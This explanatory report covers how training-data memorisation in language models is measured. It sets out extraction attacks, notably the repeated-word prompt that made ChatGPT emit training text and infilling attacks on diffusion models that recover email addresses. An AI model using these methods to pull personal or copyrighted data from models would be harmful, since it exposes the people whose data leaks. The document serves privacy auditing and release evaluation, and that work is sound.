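# Measuring memorisation and extraction risk before a language model is released

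## Memorisation, extraction and what a test before release looks for

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of documents, such as web pages, books and code, from which it learns which words tend to follow which. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar and common facts, but given the right opening, a model can also reproduce passages of its training text word for word, occasionally at great length. Measuring this before release means estimating how much training text the model retains and how easily somebody could extract it.

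Research on memorisation focuses mainly on two harms, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on both. One is the disclosure of personal data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to emit training text. Cooper (2024), a member of that team, reports in the dissertation *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* that 16.9% of the outputs they sampled contained memorised personal information. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that attackers may need only one correct output among many wrong ones, because they can check a leaked phone or card number by other means.

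The other harm is the copying of protected works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published, with the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and got back a near-perfect copy of the whole book. This is an extreme case, since by their measure most of the 14 models they tested had not memorised most of the 200 books. Whether a model that stores a book is legally a copy of it is a separate question.

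### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A separate rule, the decoding method, then picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on copyright and memorisation, gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably rank "time" first after "once upon a".

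Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt yields one fixed output. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the output can vary between runs. Many commercial products sample, often from only the k most probable tokens ("top-k" sampling). They may also set a "temperature", which divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, a higher one evens them out, and one close to zero amounts to greedy decoding.

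The generation probability of a passage is the probability that the model outputs exactly that passage in one attempt, for a fixed prompt and decoding method. It is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each computed with the prompt and all the earlier tokens in place:

P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the training data contain the sentence "The meeting is at noon in Leeds", and an evaluator prompts with "The meeting is at". The passage to recover is three tokens long, and the (invented) probabilities are these:

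| Text so far | Next token of the passage | Its probability | Model's top-ranked token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is at | noon | 0.8 | noon |
| The meeting is at noon | in | 0.4 | on (0.5) |
| The meeting is at noon in | Leeds | 0.9 | Leeds |

The product is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288, so plain sampling produces the passage about 29% of the time. Greedy decoding never produces it, because it picks "on" at the second step. Top-k sampling with k = 2 would keep only "on" and "in" at that step and rescale their probabilities, raising "in" from 0.4 to about 0.44. The probability of generating a passage therefore depends on the prompt and the decoding method, and means little if reported without them.

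The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If every token had a probability of 90%, a model would produce a three-token passage 73% of the time, a 50-token passage about 0.5% of the time and a 100-token passage about 0.003% of the time. A high probability for a long passage is therefore striking. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured 35.2% for a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 1 30B, an earlier Meta model, so someone supplying the preceding words would need fewer than three attempts on average to extract it. The evaluator can calculate this probability without repeated attempts by feeding the model the whole passage once and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each true token.

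The problem with greedy decoding in the Leeds example also occurs in real models. Hayes and colleagues describe a 50-token passage from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy decoding matches the passage for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token ranks second, so greedy decoding picks a different one and the output diverges from the passage. If it had picked the correct token, every later token of the passage would have ranked first. A yes-or-no greedy test records this passage as not extracted, yet top-k sampling outputs it 16.2% of the time.

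### Memorised, extracted, regurgitated

A model has memorised a passage when it encodes information about that specific passage, so that it gives the passage an unusually high probability compared with similar text that was not in its training data. Extraction is getting a model to output a memorised passage by prompting it. Regurgitation is the output of a memorised passage, whether or not the user sought it. For example, a student who asks for help with an essay may receive a paragraph from a newspaper article without having tried to extract it. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that memorisation happens during training and is a property of the model, whereas extraction and regurgitation happen later, when the model generates text. A memorised passage that appears in the output must already have been in the model, but much of what a model memorises does not appear in its output.

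In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, for example, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) scored overlapping 50-token passages across the whole of *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, and across a book that the same author published after that model's training ended. Once they had removed the newer book's quotations from older sources, none of its passages scored above 10⁻²¹, which is equivalent to roughly 38% per token over 50 tokens. On this evidence, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* that scores just above 10⁻²¹. But an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that passage once, which at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

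Such passages are not rare. In the same model, passages above the line cover 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker allowed 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book verbatim. Cooper and Grimmelmann define memorisation slightly differently, as the possibility of reconstructing a near-exact copy from the model "through any means". It is debatable whether the passage at 10⁻²¹ meets that definition, since the only known way to find it in the model is to have the text already. For someone assessing a release, the probability definition has the advantage of giving a number.

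### What a failed attempt leaves open

An evaluator who prompts a model and gets no training text back has learned only that this prompt, with this decoding method and this many attempts, did not extract any. The decoding method alone can make a test miss a memorised text, as the Pythia passage shows, and the choice of prompt can make it miss far more.

Nasr and colleagues first tested the model behind ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo, by giving it short random strings from Wikipedia, a method that had worked well on other models. It produced almost no training text and looked about 50 times more private than any earlier model. They then asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It did so for a while, then began producing text that read like ordinary web pages, some of it copied from the training data. Under this attack the model emitted training text 150 times more often than when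 it behaved normally, and $200 worth of queries recovered over ten thousand training examples. The model was the same in both tests and, as Cooper and Grimmelmann put it, had memorised the text all along. They add that no known method can guarantee that a model has not memorised something it was trained on, so memorisation of a text can be ruled out only if the text was not in the training data.

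A test that counts only verbatim output can also understate the risk of extraction. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues remark that a passage with a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming out verbatim will often come out nearly verbatim on the first try if the decoding method is deterministic.

### Starting from the training text, or without it

Evaluators can test a model in two ways, which measure different things. In the first, an evaluator who has the training data splits a training passage in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix) and checks whether it outputs the second (the suffix). Researchers call this discoverable extraction. In the second, the evaluator imitates an attacker, who usually has no such prefix and must invent prompts that make the model output training text, then work out whether the output really is training text.

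Cooper's dissertation describes the prefix test as a loose upper bound on what an adversary could recover, and the attack as a loose lower bound. The prefix test overestimates the risk because few real attackers have the exact words that precede the secret they want, while the attack misses anything that its one method didn't find or the attacker couldn't confirm.

Early attacks found far less memorised text than prefix tests did. An attack on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, confirmed about 600 memorised sequences, whereas prefix tests on many later models put the figure at around 1% of all training data. Nasr and colleagues investigated whether the attacks were weak or the checking was inadequate. They ran the older attack again on nine open models, using prompts of only five tokens, and automatically compared a billion tokens of output from each model with its published training data.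 They found between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token training sequences per model. The older attack had been extracting training data all along, but the people running it checked outputs by hand with a search engine and could not confirm most of it. A low count from an outside attack may therefore result as much from limited checking as from low memorisation.

The upper bound is loose in another sense too, because a prefix test uses one prefix length and one decoding method and can miss memorised text, as greedy decoding missed the Pythia passage. The test is still the natural starting point before a release, when missing a leak is worse than overestimating one. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, concluded that a proper audit probably has to prompt with training data, since they knew of no other way to find text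 that appears only after a long, specific prompt.

The same paper identified the three factors that researchers still treat as the main drivers of extraction: model size, duplication (how often a passage recurs in the training data) and prompt length. In the GPT-Neo family of open models, the share of passages extracted rose roughly in line with the logarithm of each. For instance, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share extracted from the largest model from 33% to 65%, on a test set that deliberately over-represented duplicated text. Work from 2026 confirms all three factors. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) found the same near-logarithmic rise with size across 20 models, but rates differed up to a hundredfold between model families, so size alone is a poor predictor of a new model's rate. *Memorization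 Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) found that extraction rose with repetition in models trained from scratch on book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026), lengthening the prefix from 32 to 64 to 128 tokens made the true continuation more probable in all three open models tested. Unlike size and duplication, which affect what the model stores, prompt length affects only how much of the stored text a test reveals.

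### What the developer can see

How good a test can be depends heavily on the tester's access to the model's weights and training data. With fully open models, anyone can inspect both. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models built for memorisation research, argues for such models because researchers know everything they were trained on. With a model like Llama, the weights are public but the training data are not. An outsider who has good reason to think a particular book was in the data can still compute its generation probability, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did for books from Books3, a pirated collection known to have been used to train several models. With a closed product like ChatGPT, outsiders have access to neither, so Nasr and colleagues had to assemble nine terabytes of public web text as a stand-in for the training set. Their count missed any memorised text that was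 not in the stand-in, such as a private or licensed document.

The developer has the training data, the weights and the probabilities. It can take prefixes from the real training set, including parts that no outsider could guess, and count how often each passage recurs there. It can search that set for anything the model outputs. It can also compute generation probabilities to find passages, like the one with a probability of 10⁻²¹, that no practical amount of sampling would produce.

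A developer cannot test a model on all of its training data. Carlini and colleagues estimated that running every sequence in an 800-gigabyte training set through a model of 6 billion parameters, small by current standards, would take more than 30 years on a single graphics processor of the time. They instead tested about 50,000 sequences at a time, which took a few hours. Developers who publish a memorisation rate also work from a sample, usually testing whether the model reproduces 50 tokens of each passage. The choice of sample matters a good deal because a model is most likely to reproduce the most heavily duplicated passages. A uniform random draw of 50,000 sequences covered at most 0.02% of that training set and was unlikely to include enough of these passages to show how readily the model reproduces them.

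## The memorisation rate that developers report

The memorisation rate that developers publish is usually the share of passages that pass one version of the prefix test, in which the prefix and suffix are 50 tokens each. This version is largely Google's convention. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of commercial models, cites eight earlier audits of this kind, of which seven were Google's own and one was Meta's audit of Llama 3.

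### The test, step by step

1. Draw a sample of documents from the training data.
2. Take 100 consecutive tokens from each. The first 50 are the prefix and the next 50 are the suffix.
3. Give the model the prefix and nothing else, and generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
4. Compare the output with the true suffix. In an exact match all 50 tokens are right. In an approximate match the output is within an edit distance of 10%.
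5. Divide the number of matches by the number of passages tested.

If 350 of 700,000 passages match, the memorisation rate is 0.05%.

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Over 50 tokens, a 10% limit allows five edits. This is more lenient than comparing the texts position by position. If the model skips the tenth token of the suffix but gets the rest right, every later token sits one place too early, and a position-by-position comparison finds about 40 errors. The edit distance is only two, because inserting the missing token and deleting the surplus one at the end restores the original. An output that differs substantially from the original fails under either measure. The greedy output for the Pythia passage, which diverged after 36 tokens, would count as an approximate match only if at least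 nine of the last 14 tokens matched the original in the same order.

A model is more likely to match a short suffix by chance than a long one. Cooper and colleagues tried every suffix length from 1 to 50 tokens on OLMo 2 32B, an open model, using 5,000 training passages and 5,000 similar passages that the model had never seen. With a one-token suffix, greedy decoding reproduced the suffix for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the unseen ones, so a match was very weak evidence of memorisation. With a 50-token suffix, the figures were 0.74% (37 passages) and 0.02% (one passage).

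There is less reason to prefer a prefix of exactly 50 tokens. Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts extract more. When Satvaty and colleagues placed retrieved passages before a short prefix, the probability of the true suffix shifted noticeably. This effect shrank as they lengthened the prefix from 32 to 128 tokens, and the test increasingly exposed the same passages with or without the added text. Because 50 tokens is near the short end of that range, where added text has more effect, a rate measured with a 50-token prefix and no text before it may not hold for other prompts.

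### Google's figures

Google runs the test on Gemini and on Gemma, its family of open-weight models. *Gemma 2* (2024) defines memorisation narrowly, as whether suitable prompts can make the model generate near-copies of training examples. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) adds that Google does not mean to imply that a model "contains" its training data. In this report's terms, Google's memorisation rate measures extraction with one kind of prompt.

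A model's measured memorisation rate can depend heavily on which text the evaluator samples. *Gemma* (2024) compared Google's first Gemma models with PaLM, an older Google model, using a method that relied on overlap between the models' training sets. There was little overlap, and Gemma's rate was much lower than PaLM's. When Google instead estimated the rate for the same Gemma models over all their training data, it was comparable to PaLM's.

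For Gemma 2, Google reported memorisation rates below 0.1% and said the model memorised code, wiki pages and scientific text more than other material. For Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5, Google used the 50-token prefix and suffix and counted both exact and approximate matches. The Gemini 2.5 sample contained over 700,000 documents from different parts of the training data. Google describes the Gemma 3 sample only as "a large portion" of the training data, spread uniformly across its component corpora.

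Google does not state the decoding method in its accounts of these tests, although the method can determine whether a passage counts as extracted. It reports the memorisation rates only as bars on a logarithmic chart. Readers can see that the new models' rates are well below those of their predecessors, but cannot read off precise values to compare with other developers' rates.

Google reports about 1.5 approximate matches for every exact match in the first Gemma models, 14 in Gemini 1.5 and 24 in Gemma 3. An exact-match test on Gemma 3 would catch only about 4% of the passages that the looser test catches. Google calls approximate memorisation less severe, which is debatable if the output is a paragraph of a novel with two words changed. The Gemma 3 results also depart from the usual finding that extraction rises steadily with model size. The model with 1 billion parameters memorised less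 than the others, but those with 4, 12 and 27 billion differed only marginally.

Google also tried the repeated-word attack that Nasr and colleagues had used on ChatGPT. It prompted the Gemini models 3,750 times, using 125 different single-token characters. The Gemini 2.5 models stopped repeating and produced other text about 59% of the time, and roughly 0.2% of those outputs, or four or five in total, matched training data. Google found that the matching text was often boilerplate code or web content.

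Unlike the earlier Gemma reports, the newest one, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), gives no memorisation rate. It also has no section on memorisation. Google reports that it filtered the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation" and to remove certain personal information. Only a test of the trained model could show how well the filtering worked. Google may have run one without publishing the result, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the decline in the rate from Gemma 1 to Gemma 3 has continued.

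### Meta's figures for Llama 3

Meta's figures are older and more explicit. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) it measured how often the model's output included the true continuation word for word, for passages of two lengths:

| Model | English, 50 tokens | All languages, 50 tokens | All languages, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26% | 0.24% | 1.11% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60% | 0.55% | 3.56% |
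| Llama 3 405B | 1.13% | 1.03% | 3.91% |

Meta called these rates low and roughly on par with those of Llama 2, which were 0.20% at 7 billion parameters and 0.47% at 70 billion on English text. Meta acknowledged that other researchers recommend looking beyond exact matches and searching for more effective prompts.

The rates in the last column, for 1,000 tokens, are several times higher than those for shorter passages, even though a long passage should be harder to reproduce because every extra token is another chance to go wrong. Meta does not explain this. It varied the length of the prompt as well as the length of the target, so the longer tests may have given the model more context. They also drew on different text, since a book or a long software licence can supply a passage of 1,000 tokens but a short web page cannot. The columns therefore measure different things, and the higher rates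 do not show that Llama 3 reproduces long passages more easily.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Llama 3 8B scored 0.24% and the Gemma 2 models scored below 0.1%, but Meta and Google used different training sets and sampled them differently. Changing the sample alone can turn a comparable rate into a much lower one, as it did in the comparison between Gemma and PaLM.

Outside researchers can run the test on models whose training data are public. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found that between 1.0% and 2.2% of outputs from three open models reproduced the next 50 tokens of the source document. These estimates are fairly uncertain because they used only about 1,000 prompts for each combination of model and training corpus. The highest rate, 2.15% for the Comma model, had a 95% interval from 1.35% to 3.01%. A release test with hundreds of thousands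 of passages has far less sampling error, but a larger sample does not correct bias in how the passages were selected.

### Screening the matches for personal information

A match that contains somebody's home address matters more than one that contains a software licence. For Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5, Google ran the matched outputs through its Sensitive Data Protection service, which uses broad rules to detect many types of potentially personal information and rates each finding as low, medium or high severity. Google counted an output as personal if the service flagged it at any severity, and found no personal information in the matched outputs of either family. The first Gemma models had reproduced some text that Google classed as potentially personal.

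Google notes that the service ignores context and so flags too much. For instance, it could count a company's published phone number as personal. This over-flagging makes a result of zero more reassuring, but the service can still miss personal data because it checks only outputs that have already passed the matching test. Suppose the model continues a prefix with a person's correct phone number and then gets the rest of the sentence wrong. If the output differs from the original by more than five tokens, it fails even the approximate test, and the service never checks it for personal data.

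Detection rules also work best on information with a recognisable format, such as an email address or a card number. They may miss a sentence about a named person's illness, even though disclosing it could do more harm. An evaluator could reduce both problems by first finding the training passages that contain personal information, then testing whether the model reproduces the sensitive part of each.

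### What an average hides

An average rate can be low even though some documents are almost entirely extractable. Meta's Llama 3 report gives a rate of 0.60% on English text for the 70B model, which Meta released as Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the same model. Both results can be true because a single book has almost no effect on the average. A novel of 100,000 tokens that appears once in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens makes up one part in 100 million, so a uniform sample of 700,000 passages has less than a 1% chance of including even one passage from the novel.

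Popular books are rarely in the data only once, of course, and models memorise repeated text more readily. But most passages in a uniform sample occur once, so they dominate the average. Suppose that 99.9% of the passages an evaluator draws occur once in the training data and the other 0.1% occur hundreds of times. Suppose also that the model reproduces 0.01% of the first group and 30% of the second. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens to the average:

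| Passages | Number drawn | Number reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occur once | 699,300 | 70 | 0.01% |
| Occur hundreds of times | 700 | 210 | 30% |
| All | 700,000 | 280 | 0.04% |

The developer would publish a rate of 0.04%. Someone whose text is in the second group faces a risk 750 times the published rate, and three-quarters of all the matches come from that group.

The remedy is to sample passages in each frequency group separately and report a rate for each group. For Llama 3, Meta used a rolling hash to count how often each run of n tokens occurred in the training data, then sampled passages at different frequencies. But it published only averages weighted by how common each kind of passage was, which hide the differences between groups. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* gives separate extraction rates for sequences that occur once, two to nine times, and ten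 or more times.

The reported rate also depends on how the evaluator weights different types of text. Suppose a training set is 95% web pages, with a memorisation rate of 0.02%, and 5% code, with a rate of 0.5%. The average is 0.044% if the evaluator samples in proportion to size, but 0.26%, nearly six times as high, if the evaluator draws equal numbers from each type. Google describes the Gemma 3 sample as "distributed uniformly across different corpora", which could mean either method.

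How often a text appears in the training data helps predict whether a model will reproduce it, but not whether reproducing it would do harm. Much of the most heavily duplicated text is harmless boilerplate, while a leaked medical record may appear only once. A breakdown by frequency is therefore most useful if it also separates sensitive or protected text from the rest.

### What a result of zero allows

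Sometimes the test finds no matches. Google reported this in *VaultGemma* (2025) for a model trained with differential privacy, after testing about a million samples. The model may still have memorised passages outside the sample, and the evaluator can calculate how many there could be, given this result.

Let p be the true share of passages that the model would reproduce under the test. If the evaluator draws n passages independently, the probability that none of them match is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, a clean result is very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

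(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

If a test of a million passages finds no matches, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about three per million. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

A bound of three per million can still allow for many memorised passages because training sets are so large. For example, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains 100 billion passages of 100 tokens each, and three per million of those is 300,000 passages. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show whether it is. Lowering the bound to 300 passages would take a billion samples without a match.

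Google also found zero cases of personal information in Gemini 2.5's matched outputs. If its 700,000 documents were an independent random sample, the upper bound on the rate would be about 4.3 per million. In the same assumed corpus, there could still be up to about 430,000 passages that the model would reproduce and the screening service would flag.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent. A million passages from a thousand books are much less informative than a million passages from a million documents, because a model that has memorised one page of a book has probably memorised others. The bound also applies only to the prompts and decoding method used in the test.

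Testing rare but sensitive text directly is better than enlarging the general sample. Suppose 50,000 passages in the assumed corpus come from medical records. A uniform sample of a million passages covers one part in 100,000 of the corpus, so it would include an average of 0.5 medical passages. Testing all 50,000 would take a twentieth of the effort and eliminate sampling error.

### Models that do not write from left to right

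The standard test prompts a model with the text that comes before a passage, because it assumes that the model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model is instead trained to restore randomly hidden tokens from the visible text on both sides. To generate text, it starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order. An attacker can therefore give the model any part of a passage and have it fill in the rest.

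Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, measured how much extraction depends on which part of a passage the attacker has. They fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 sequences, then revealed half of a 100-token passage and checked whether the model restored the other half exactly. When they revealed the first 50 tokens, as in the standard test, LLaDA restored 0.18% of passages and Dream 0.04%. When they instead revealed 25 tokens at each end, the rates rose to 0.41% and 0.14%. A prefix test alone would therefore have missed more than half of what an attacker with the same amount of text could extract. Wang and Asokan used fine-tuning because the original training data of both models are secret, so these are not the rates a developer would find at release.

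The gap was larger for personal information. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the models on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and imagined an attacker who has a copy of the emails with the addresses blacked out. LLaDA recovered 16.3% of the addresses when given the text before each one, and 40.5% when given the text on both sides. Before fine-tuning it recovered only 1.4%, so it was mostly recalling the addresses rather than guessing them from context.

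Diffusion models may still leak less than conventional ones. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the same emails, recovered 35.9% of the addresses from the preceding text alone. The share rose to about 50% when the attacker generated 16 candidates for each address and chose the one that best fitted the text after it. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, training a diffusion model and a left-to-right model of the same size on the same data. They tested 3,000 email addresses from the fine-tuning data and counted those that an attacker had at least an even chance of recovering within 10,000 attempts. The left-to-right model yielded 213 and the diffusion model at most 16. However, they used only prefix prompts, which Wang and Asokan found to understate what a diffusion model leaks.

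The result also depends on how many steps the model takes to fill in the blanks. When it fills several in one step, it chooses each token without seeing the others. Suppose a gap of two tokens could be "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. If the model fills both blanks at once, it produces "New York" only a quarter of the time, because it may also produce "New Angeles" or "Los York". If it fills them one after the other, it produces "New York" half the time, because the first token determines the second. Luo and colleagues proved that, for a fixed order of filling, using smaller steps never lowers the probability of exact recovery, provided that extra correct context never makes the model's predictions worse. In their test of email addresses, they could recover 9 addresses from LLaDA-8B when it filled all the blanks in a single step, and 179 when it filled one token at a time.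 A developer who tests with few steps could therefore report a much lower rate than an attacker using more steps would find.

Some left-to-right models raise a similar problem. Developers often train coding assistants to fill in the middle of a file by rearranging some training documents so that the beginning and end come before the middle. When von Arx and Dieudonné tested such models with prefixes alone, they extracted less than from conventionally trained models if the text was repeated few times in the training data, and more if it was repeated many times. The longer the passage to be recovered, the more repetitions were needed before the fill-in-the-middle models yielded more. A test that requires recovering 50 tokens could therefore rank two models differently from a test that requires fewer. Evaluators should also test fill-in-the-middle models with text on both sides of the gap, since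 users will prompt them that way.

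## When a match is evidence of memorisation

The prefix test counts a passage as extracted whenever the model outputs it. But a model can output a passage from its training data without having memorised it, either because the prompt reveals the passage or because the text is so predictable that any good model would write it. An evaluator needs a way to tell how many matches arise like this.

A match is clearly not evidence of memorisation when the prompt contains the text to be matched. Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and told it to repeat them exactly. It succeeded for 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 entries dated after its training ended. The first figure would be an alarming extraction rate on its own, but the model was copying from the prompt in both cases, so neither figure measures what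 it had memorised.

If a definition of extraction allows any prompt, it counts text as extracted even when the prompt contains that text and asks the model to repeat it. "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021), which describes an attack on GPT-2, avoids this problem by using only short prompts. The attack still produced many false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, which a model will continue no matter where it learned to count.

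A more serious method can also count a passage as memorised when the model could not have seen it. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a passage is memorised if some prompt shorter than the passage makes the model output it. The reasoning is that a short prompt cannot hold the whole passage, so the model must supply the rest. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". A computer search found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token line, so the line passed. They then tried a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, about imagining the worst and then doing something about it. The search found a 22-token prompt for this 23-token remark, so it passed too, although Brunson made it about three years after the model came out.

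This single counterexample needs some qualification. Cooper and colleagues had loosened the pass condition, because in 11 of 16 runs the original software accepted prompts that did not make the model produce the passage. Their condition was a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 per token, which guarantees only a 9% chance of producing the whole 23-token remark in one attempt. The Brunson prompt also contained several words of the remark, including "worst" and "scenario", whereas the Gretzky prompt shared no such words with its line. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but passing the test is weak evidence of that unless unseen quotations rarely pass, which nobody had checked. Schwarzschild and colleagues had tested random strings and recent news sentences, and none passed, but those tests used different models from the ones behind their main results.

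### Comparing with text the model never saw

To check whether a match is evidence of memorisation, the evaluator runs the same test on controls, which are similar passages that were not in the training data. The model cannot have memorised the controls, so their scores show how high a passage can score only because its text is predictable or the prompt gives some of it away.

The controls should resemble the training passages in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the score. For Wikipedia, an evaluator can draw training passages from entries dated before the model's training cutoff and controls from entries dated after it. The prompts, decoding method and scoring rule must be the same for both.

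Earlier studies often made such comparisons informally, if at all. For example, Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 Enron emails from its training data and 10,000 unseen emails from a 2007 dataset for testing spam filters. They counted the emails that an attacker would have a 90% chance of extracting within 500,000 attempts, which came to 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the unseen ones. The gap is large enough to be convincing, but the two sets are only loosely matched, since one company's business emails differ from a spam-filter collection in more ways than whether the model was trained on them. Hayes and colleagues also did not use the unseen emails to set the score above which they could call a particular email memorised.

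### Setting a threshold

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a rule with a known error rate, using a conformal test, a statistical method that relies only on how scores rank against each other. The evaluator first fixes the extraction test and an acceptable false-positive rate, which is how often unseen text may wrongly count as memorised. The next step is to score N controls, usually by generation probability, and then score each training passage in the same way. Each training passage gets a p-value:

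p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

The evaluator calls the passage memorised if its p-value is no greater than the chosen false-positive rate.

This works because an unseen passage of the same kind as the controls would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 passages. With 99 controls, it would have a 5% chance of ranking in the top five, whatever the distribution of scores. A passage that ties with a control ranks below it, which can only make the test stricter.

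Suppose an evaluator has 99 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 5%. The five highest control scores are 0.02, 0.006, 0.0011, 0.0004 and 0.00009, and all the others are lower. (These numbers are invented.) The threshold is the fifth-highest score, 0.00009, and a training passage must score above it:

| Training passage | Generation probability | Controls scoring at least as high | p-value | Result |
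|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 | Memorised |
| B | 0.0005 | 3 | 0.04 | Memorised |
| C | 0.00009 | 5 | 0.06 | No claim |

Passage B counts as memorised even though the model would output it only once in 2,000 attempts on average. Whether an attacker could extract it depends on how many queries they can make.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold would rise to the highest control score, 0.02, and only passage A would pass. The evaluator cannot use a rate below 1%, because the smallest possible p-value with 99 controls is 1/100. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

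The same threshold gives a rate for the whole sample. Suppose the evaluator tests 1,000 training passages and 120 of them, or 12%, score above 0.00009. About 5% of unseen passages would do so too. The calibrated memorisation rate is the difference:

calibrated rate = share of training passages above the threshold − false-positive rate = 12% − 5% = 7%

The calculation estimates how far the total of 120 passages exceeds the number that predictability alone would produce. It does not show which of those passages are false positives.

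The 5% is also an average over the sets of controls that the evaluator might have drawn, so an unlucky draw can set the threshold too low. If the evaluator draws 99 controls independently, the actual false-positive rate will fall between about 1.7% and 10% in 95% of draws. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the range is 0.03% to 0.20%.

In the repetition experiment, this procedure gives the right answer without a special rule about prompts. The unseen entries score as high as the training entries, so the threshold is the maximum possible score and no entry passes.

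### OLMo 2 on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, using the 5,000 training passages and 5,000 unseen ones from their suffix-length experiment. All came from Wikipedia: the training passages from entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, and the controls from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of either 10 or 50 tokens. With greedy decoding, the results were:

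| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Floor as a share of the training rate | 24% | 5% |

With 10-token suffixes, predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate of 7.54%. An evaluator who tested only training passages would have attributed all of it to memorisation.

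With 50-token suffixes, the floor falls to 0.04%. The model reproduced only one control, or 0.02%, but the floor is twice that because the p-value formula adds one to the count. That one match contained text from before the cutoff, so the model had probably memorised it.

A low floor still matters when the reported rate is also low, as it was for Gemma 2. Suppose a developer measures a rate of 0.05% and finds no matches among 5,000 controls. By the rule of three, the rate for unseen text could still be as high as 0.06%, so the developer could not rule out that predictability explains the whole result. A convincing comparison would need many more controls and a separate floor for approximate matches, which are more likely than exact ones to occur by chance.

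Greedy decoding shows only whether the output matches, so the evaluator cannot choose the false-positive rate. Generation probabilities allow a fairer comparison between the two suffix lengths because the evaluator can set the same rate for both. Cooper and colleagues set it at 0.1%, using top-k sampling with k = 40. The threshold for 10-token suffixes was 0.95, because the model assigned very high probabilities to some unseen continuations. For 50-token suffixes it was 0.0000089, equivalent to about 79% per token. The calibrated rates were 1.06% for the short suffixes and 2.64% for the long ones. The short suffixes therefore provided less evidence of memorisation, even though they had produced ten times as many exact matches under greedy decoding.

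Calibration also helps with a doubt about model size. Larger models reproduce more training text, but they are better at predicting text of any kind, so some of the increase might have nothing to do with memorisation. Cooper and colleagues therefore compared three sizes of OLMo 2 on the same 50-token passages, setting a separate threshold for each model. They used plain sampling and removed the controls that they had found to contain older text:

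| False-positive rate | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.74% | 3.68% | 3.70% |
| 1% | 7.62% | 9.08% | 11.38% |
| 10% | 15.78% | 19.82% | 23.22% |

The 13B and 32B models had both clearly memorised more than the smallest model. At the strictest setting the two were indistinguishable, but at looser settings the 32B model showed more memorisation.

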